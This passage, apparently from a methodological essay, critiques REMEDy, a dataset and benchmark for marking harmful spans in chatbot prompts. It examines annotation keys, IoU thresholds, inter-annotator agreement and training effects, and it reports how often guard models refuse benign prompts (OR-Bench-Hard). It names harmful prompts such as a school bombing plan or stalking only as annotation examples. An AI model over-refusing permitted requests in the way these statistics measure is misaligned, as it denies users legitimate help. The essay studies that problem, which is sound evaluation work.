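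But the key records where the words came from, not whether they are harmful. A request to correct some grammar is harmless, but *PromptLocate* treats it as a problem because it came from somebody other than the user. In a mixed prompt, the same user wrote every part, so a system can't use authorship to tell the harmful part from the rest.

Joining texts can also change what they mean. If a designer takes the poem and the booking from a collection of harmless requests and the address clause from a collection of stalking requests, the key matches A's marking exactly. It leaves out C's objection, which is to the combination, because the designer labelled the booking as harmless before it stood next to the address. In the version that asks where the ex took her photos, all three parts could come from harmless collections, so the key would be empty even though the whole request might worry any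 reader.

People's own requests also tend to be more coherent than constructed ones. In the birthday request, "her" refers back to "my ex" and "nearby" may refer to the address. Clauses from unrelated sources wouldn't have such links unless the designer rewrote them, and a system could use the sudden change of subject to find the join without recognising any harm. Jia and colleagues use this mismatch as one of their defence's clues. When they made the test harder by mixing some of the surrounding text into the insertion, ROUGE-L fell from 0.97 to 0.86.

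Designers can check for this shortcut by joining two harmless requests. A system that detects harm should mark nothing, while one that has learned to detect joins will often mark one of the two. Designers can also have a few people read the finished prompts without seeing the key. If those readers find harm in a part that came from a harmless source, the original label no longer fits, and the designer should correct the key or leave the prompt out.

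## REMEDy: reported accuracy on harmful spans in prompts

Most datasets with marked spans contain online comments or text written by language models. REMEDy, which Piano and colleagues published in August 2026, contains prompts to chatbots, so its scores come closer than most to measuring harm localization. The best model in the paper finds spans with an F1 of 0.84. The answer key combines methods already described: labels inherited from other datasets, marking by hand, model drafts that people corrected, and paraphrases.

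### Building the answer key

Of REMEDy's 6,011 prompts, the researchers sampled 5,287 from existing collections and had a language model write the other 724.

| Source | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 0 | 1,000 |
| OR-Bench | 760 | 637 |
| AEGIS | 524 | 655 |
| ToxicChat | 543 | 139 |
| Alpaca-Benign | 779 | 0 |
| XSTest | 250 | 0 |
| Synthetic paraphrases | 155 | 569 |

Each prompt automatically received one of three labels according to its source: "malicious", "benign" or "doubtful". Doubtful prompts, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", look dangerous but aren't. The label determines which spans a prompt can have. Malicious prompts get spans for harmful acts and their targets, doubtful prompts get only "harmless" spans, and benign prompts get none. Piano and colleagues don't describe any step where an annotator could reject the label, so a wrong label puts wrong spans into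 the answer key, as in the puzzle version of the birthday request. Wrong labels are probably rarer here than among the borderline prompts in AIMS, because many of REMEDy's prompts are plainly harmful or innocent.

Annotators choose from 21 span categories: 14 for harmful content, six for targets and one for harmless phrases. No category is specific to stalking or invasion of privacy, so annotators would have to label the address clause in the birthday request as a "crime act" or a "digital crime and violation". They set span boundaries by the full-phrase rule, which favours A's marking of that request.

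People marked the first 1,000 prompts by hand, revising the rules as they went. After that, a language model drafted the spans, a program removed any that didn't occur in the prompt or had an invalid label, and people reviewed every prompt. The paper describes reviewers correcting labels and deleting redundant or spurious spans, but doesn't mention them adding spans the model had missed. If they rarely did, the ground truth lacks those spans. There is also the usual risk that the draft influenced the reviewers.

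The synthetic prompts are paraphrases of existing ones. The model that wrote them had to replace each marked span with an equivalent expression and keep the number, type and nesting of spans the same. They make up 12% of the dataset but 19% of the unsafe prompts. The researchers made three splits, each with 5,111 prompts for training and 900 for testing, but they don't mention keeping a paraphrase and its original on the same side of each split. If they ignored this link, about 85% of the paraphrases in a test set have their original in the training set, where a model could have learned the pattern of spans. That might raise a tuned model's score by a few points.

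### What the 0.84 includes

The tuned models in the table were trained on REMEDy. NuNER Zero is a small model built for extracting spans. The last two models received only written instructions and examples. In both detection columns, a predicted span is correct if its IoU with any span in the answer key is at least 0.5. Classification also requires the right category.

| Model | Detection F1, strict | Detection F1, relaxed | Classification F1, strict |
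|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| NuNER Zero, tuned | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.41 |

Under the strict rules, a model must also mark phrases that only look harmful, such as "kill an enemy in Counter-Strike". Under the relaxed rules, doubtful prompts count as benign, so a model that marks nothing in them is correct. Switching to the relaxed rules cuts Gemma's lead over Llama 3.3 70B from 20 points to 9. More than half of the lead comes from prompts that contain no harm, where a model scores well by following REMEDy's convention for marking phrases that only look harmful. An operator who only wants to know which part of a request to decline does not need those phrases marked. The remaining nine points may reflect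 better localization, but the tuned models could also learn from 5,111 examples how long REMEDy's spans are and when to mark a target separately.

The detection score also ignores a span's category. A model that marks "kill the lights" as a violent act gets full credit, although a guard that acted on this mark would refuse a harmless request. The classification score penalises that mistake, but it also penalises mistakes that hardly matter for safety, such as labelling offensive language as hateful or discriminatory, which made up about 45% of the errors on offensive language. A more useful score would merge the 14 harmful categories into one and keep harmful spans separate from harmless ones. The researchers could calculate it from the predictions they already have.

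Prompts with no marked spans may also affect the relaxed scores. About half of the test prompts are safe, and the paper doesn't make clear how leaving them unmarked counts toward the average. If every prompt has equal weight and a safe prompt left unmarked scores 1, a model that marks nothing in any safe prompt needs an F1 of only 0.76 on the unsafe ones to reach 0.88 overall. If the researchers instead pooled the spans from all prompts, safe prompts left unmarked add nothing to the score, and 0.88 better describes how well the model marks unsafe prompts.

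### The threshold of one half

Piano and colleagues took the 0.5 threshold from HateXplain and defended it by inspecting predictions with an IoU between 0.5 and 0.6. They concluded that the model consistently found the core of the harm but typically left out inessential words or added a related clause. They gave three examples, all of which a threshold of 0.6 would reject.

| Difference between the model's span and the key | Reported IoU | IoU by word position |
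|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out "ensuring the tone is disrespectful" | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| The model leaves out "in a business setting" | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| The model adds a second bomb at a school | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The two omissions support the defence. A request to take advantage of marginalised groups is just as harmful without "in a business setting". The request for a disrespectful tone begins with "impolite", which the model did mark.

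The bomb example supports a lower threshold for a different reason: the model's answer is better than the key. The key marks a plan to set off a bomb in a school canteen, and the model also marked a second bomb at the main entrance. Piano and colleagues describe the addition as extra context and say such additions were not part of the ground truth, but it is a second attack. A chatbot that declined only what the key marks would still help to plan it. A threshold of 0.6 would count the model's answer as an error. A threshold of 0.5 would accept it but would not show that the key is incomplete.

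The reported IoUs also don't match a count of word positions. In the example about tone, the key has 14 words and the model marked nine of them, which gives 9/14, or 0.64, enough to pass a threshold of 0.6. All three reported values match a comparison of the *distinct* words in each span, with punctuation left attached, so that "business," and "business" count as different words. The numerical differences are small, but this method ignores where words occur, so a model that marked the wrong occurrence of a repeated phrase would get a perfect score. Three examples aren't enough to establish how the researchers calculated their main results, but running their code would show this.

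Checking whether the threshold is too strict requires inspecting predictions just below it, not just above it. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark for detecting cultural errors, used a more systematic method. A language model judged whether each predicted error meant the same as the reference error, and the researchers looked for the IoU threshold that best reproduced its judgements. The median of these thresholds across the tested systems was 0.2. If REMEDy's spans behave similarly, a threshold of 0.5 rejects many predictions that mean the same as the key. But a lower threshold would work badly for mixed prompts, since even 0.5 accepts C's marking of the birthday request when A's is the key.

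### Results on HateXplain

Piano and colleagues also tested the models on HateXplain's highlights, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1. They reported only recall.

| Model | Recall at IoU 0.5 | Recall at IoU 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| NuNER Zero, tuned | 0.38 | 0.68 |

They attribute the gap between the two columns to span length, because their models learned to mark full phrases while HateXplain's workers often highlighted a word or two. This is plausible, but the lower threshold is too easy to meet for these results to confirm it. If the highlighted tokens in an average HateXplain post form one span, a model that marks the whole post has an IoU of 0.24 and passes. Recall doesn't penalise extra spans either. A recall of 0.92 therefore shows little more than that Gemma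 usually marks something that includes part of the highlight.

Gemma has the highest detection score on REMEDy. On HateXplain, it has the lowest recall of the four tuned chat models at 0.5, and both untuned models score higher. Some of its advantage on REMEDy probably comes from familiarity with how REMEDy marks harmful spans. Precision on HateXplain would help show whether the tuned models find the right place but mark too much around it, or simply mark a lot of text.

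### Scores from newer models

All the language models in these comparisons date from 2024, so 0.64 is a poor estimate of what an untuned model could score now. There seem to be no newer results on REMEDy's test set. The University of Cagliari's catalogue listed no citations of the paper by Piano and colleagues soon after it appeared.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports the closest recent figures. Its guard model also marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. The table compares this model's F1 with that of the larger guard by Islam and Surdeanu. In each column, both guards were trained and tested on prompts from the same collection.

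| Guard | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and Surdeanu's guard | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| Newer guard | 77.7 | 78.2 | 65.7 |

These scores aren't comparable with REMEDy's, because their word labels came from a language model and the scoring rules differ. They are also weak evidence about newer language models, since the newer guard is built on Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024. Training data matters more than the choice of guard here. When the newer guard was trained on ToxicChat instead of AEGIS2.0, its F1 on AEGIS2.0 fell from 77.7 to 63.7.

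*ToolHACE* (2026) does include 2026 models, though its spans mark false statements in the responses of systems that use software tools. A version of Qwen3.5 with only two billion parameters, trained on the dataset, reached a span F1 of 79.3 and clearly outperformed the untuned models, including GPT-5.4-mini. Adding worked examples to the instructions sharply lowered span scores for every untuned model tested. REMEDy's untuned models also received examples, which may have lowered their scores, but examples helped slightly in the tests by Goyal and colleagues. Newer models would probably score above 0.64 on REMEDy, but a small tuned model could still beat them by reproducing the annotators' habits.

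### Agreement on the key and agreement on the output

Piano and colleagues report no inter-annotator agreement for the answer key and don't say whether two people ever marked the same prompt independently. Unless the public data include such double marking, nobody can calculate how closely another careful team would have matched the key.

The paper's agreement figures are for ratings of the model's output. Seven annotators rated the spans that the tuned Gemma produced for 100 malicious prompts, scoring each set on three scales.

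| Rating | Scale | Mean | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: do the spans justify the label "malicious"? | 1 to 3 | 2.89 | 85.7% |
| Spurious spans: are any incorrect or irrelevant? | 0 to 2 | 0.28 | 69.6% |
| Comprehensibility: are the spans clear without the prompt? | 1 to 3 | 2.94 | 90.8% |

Raw agreement is how often two annotators gave the same rating, averaged over all pairs. Piano and colleagues note that all three figures exceed 60%, which they describe as a common standard for subjective annotation. But nearly all the ratings were favourable, so annotators would often agree by chance. If every rating for spurious spans was 0 or 1, a mean of 0.28 implies 72% zeros and 28% ones, and two ratings picked at random would match in 0.72² + 0.28² = 60% of cases. Correcting the observed agreement of 69.6% for chance gives a kappa of about 0.25, or less if some ratings were 2.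 For faithfulness, chance agreement is at least 80% and kappa is at most about 0.27. Random ratings in the same proportions would therefore have come within half a point of the 60% standard on spurious spans and easily passed it on faithfulness.

The high means are evidence that people find Gemma's spans reasonable, and the low kappas don't mean that the spans are bad. The ratings are less informative about which spans are wrong. Annotators reported at least one spurious span in 14% to 28% of ratings, but they agreed only slightly better than chance on which prompts had one.

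Judging finished spans is also easier than marking them independently. A, B and C might all accept "work out her new address from these photos" as a justification for the label, even though only A would have marked it. None of the scales measures whether the model missed anything, so spans that covered only the canteen bomb would still be a fully faithful justification for calling that prompt malicious.

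### What the spans add in training

The best evidence for REMEDy's labels is the experiment in which leaving out the harmless spans made models refuse more benign prompts. Piano and colleagues also trained the same three models on prompt labels alone. The table shows each model's accuracy on those benign prompts, a set called OR-Bench-Hard.

| Training labels | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
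|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt labels only | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Spans without the harmless ones | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| All spans | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The harmless spans made almost no difference to Mistral. Gemma over-refused more when trained with only harmful spans than with no spans. The size of Gemma's gain from harmless spans is uncertain, because the paper's main comparison lists the fully trained version at 0.75 accuracy on the same benchmark, which would make the gain 11 points instead of 18. Most of Gemma's improvement comes from the prompt labels, since the untuned model scored only 0.15.

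On WildGuard's test prompts, which come from a collection that REMEDy doesn't use, all three models had an F1 two points lower with all the spans than with prompt labels only. On AEGIS, their F1 was one or two points lower.

The models trained only on prompt labels had two labels, benign and malicious, while REMEDy's full task adds a third, "doubtful". Some of the gain over these models may therefore come from learning the extra label rather than from the spans. Training a model on all three labels without spans would separate the two effects.

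Even if the spans help, their boundaries may not matter. A harmless span indicates that a prompt contains something suspicious and that it's fine. Marking only "kill" might convey this as well as marking "kill the lights". In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) showed that explanations can help in training without being correct. They trained a model to rate conversations, with or without written explanations of the ratings. Real explanations worked best, but explanations made of words drawn at random from the real ones also beat training on ratings alone. Random dictionary words brought little benefit.

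A lack of benefit doesn't prove that labels are wrong, either. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that training on rationales sometimes made models perform worse. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites earlier work in which guiding models with rationales didn't necessarily help on text from a new domain. The small losses on WildGuard's prompts fit that pattern and needn't mean that REMEDy's spans are wrong.

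Piano and colleagues could test directly whether the boundaries help by moving each one a few words at random and retraining the models. If Gemma's accuracy on benign prompts stayed near 0.82, the boundaries would not be the reason for the improvement. If it fell towards 0.68, they would have much better evidence than they have now that the boundaries help.

### Few signs of mixed prompts

REMEDy doesn't report how many prompts combine a legitimate task with a harmful one. Most of its examples of malicious prompts are requests for a single thing, such as instructions for making a poison, and the school example combines two harmful acts. Mixed prompts seem more likely to come from conversations with real users, but only 139 of the 3,000 unsafe prompts come from ToxicChat, which consists of such conversations.

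When a prompt does mix harmful and legitimate requests, the key cannot record the legitimate part. Piano and colleagues describe distinguishing harmful acts from harmless text within the same prompt, but their annotation rules reserve the harmless label for doubtful prompts. The birthday request would count as malicious, so the poem and the booking would be left unlabelled. Even in doubtful prompts, the harmless label is for phrases that sound dangerous, so it would not be applied to "Write a birthday poem".

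The scoring rules also treat the legitimate part of the prompt inconsistently. If a model marks the address clause and the restaurant booking as two spans, the booking counts as a false alarm. If it marks them as one long span, the IoU with the address clause is 0.62 and the model gets full credit, even though both answers would deny the user the booking.

REMEDy's scores therefore mainly measure how well a model finds the harmful phrase in a harmful request. They provide little evidence of whether a model can separate that request from a legitimate one beside it.

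### A re-annotation that would test the scores

A modest project could fill most of these gaps. Researchers would take 300 prompts from one of REMEDy's test sets, add 100 mixed prompts from real users, and have five people annotate each one independently. At three minutes per annotation, this would take about 100 hours.

Annotators would see neither the inherited label nor the model's draft. They would decide whether the prompt is harmful, list its separate tasks, say which ones a chatbot should decline, and only then mark spans under REMEDy's rules. The 300 test prompts should include some that people marked by hand and some that a model drafted. If the new marks match the original ones clearly better on the hand-marked prompts than on the model-drafted prompts, the drafts probably influenced the answer key. The comparison would be imperfect because the original annotators were still revising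 their rules during the first 1,000 prompts.

The next step is to score the annotators as if they were systems. *CzechTopic* (2026), a benchmark for locating topics in historical documents, compares each annotator with all the others and averages the results. Doing this with REMEDy's threshold and F1 would give a human score to compare with Gemma's 0.84. Gemma should also be scored against each new annotator separately. If the annotators score 0.90 against one another and Gemma scores only 0.75 against them, much of the 0.84 reflects one team's habits. If both scores are near 0.84, the result would support the published score. With 300 prompts, the margin of error would be around four points, small enough to confirm Gemma's lead over Llama 3.3 70B but not its one-point lead over Mistral.

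Publishing all five sets of marks would also allow deletion tests like those in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026). These tests weaken a word's effect on the model in proportion to the share of annotators who marked it, instead of removing the word completely.

Two additions would test the key without relying on exact boundaries. First, a different group of people could read each prompt with the key's harmful spans removed and say whether any harm is left, much as Lek and colleagues hid words one after another until a judge accepted the prompt or they reached a limit. These readers would notice the second bomb immediately. Second, they could look at pairs of predicted and reference spans and say whether a chatbot that acted on either would decline the same tasks. The IoU threshold that best matches their answers to the second question would be one chosen for mixed prompts. If no threshold matches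 them well, the scores should count tasks instead.

Some of REMEDy's reference labels can be checked without marking any new prompts. Islam and Surdeanu's word labels also cover ToxicChat, so many of REMEDy's 139 unsafe prompts from that collection should already have two independent sets of labels. Comparing them would take an afternoon. Language models helped produce both sets, so close agreement might only reflect biases the models share, but frequent disagreement would be an early sign of problems with REMEDy's reference labels.
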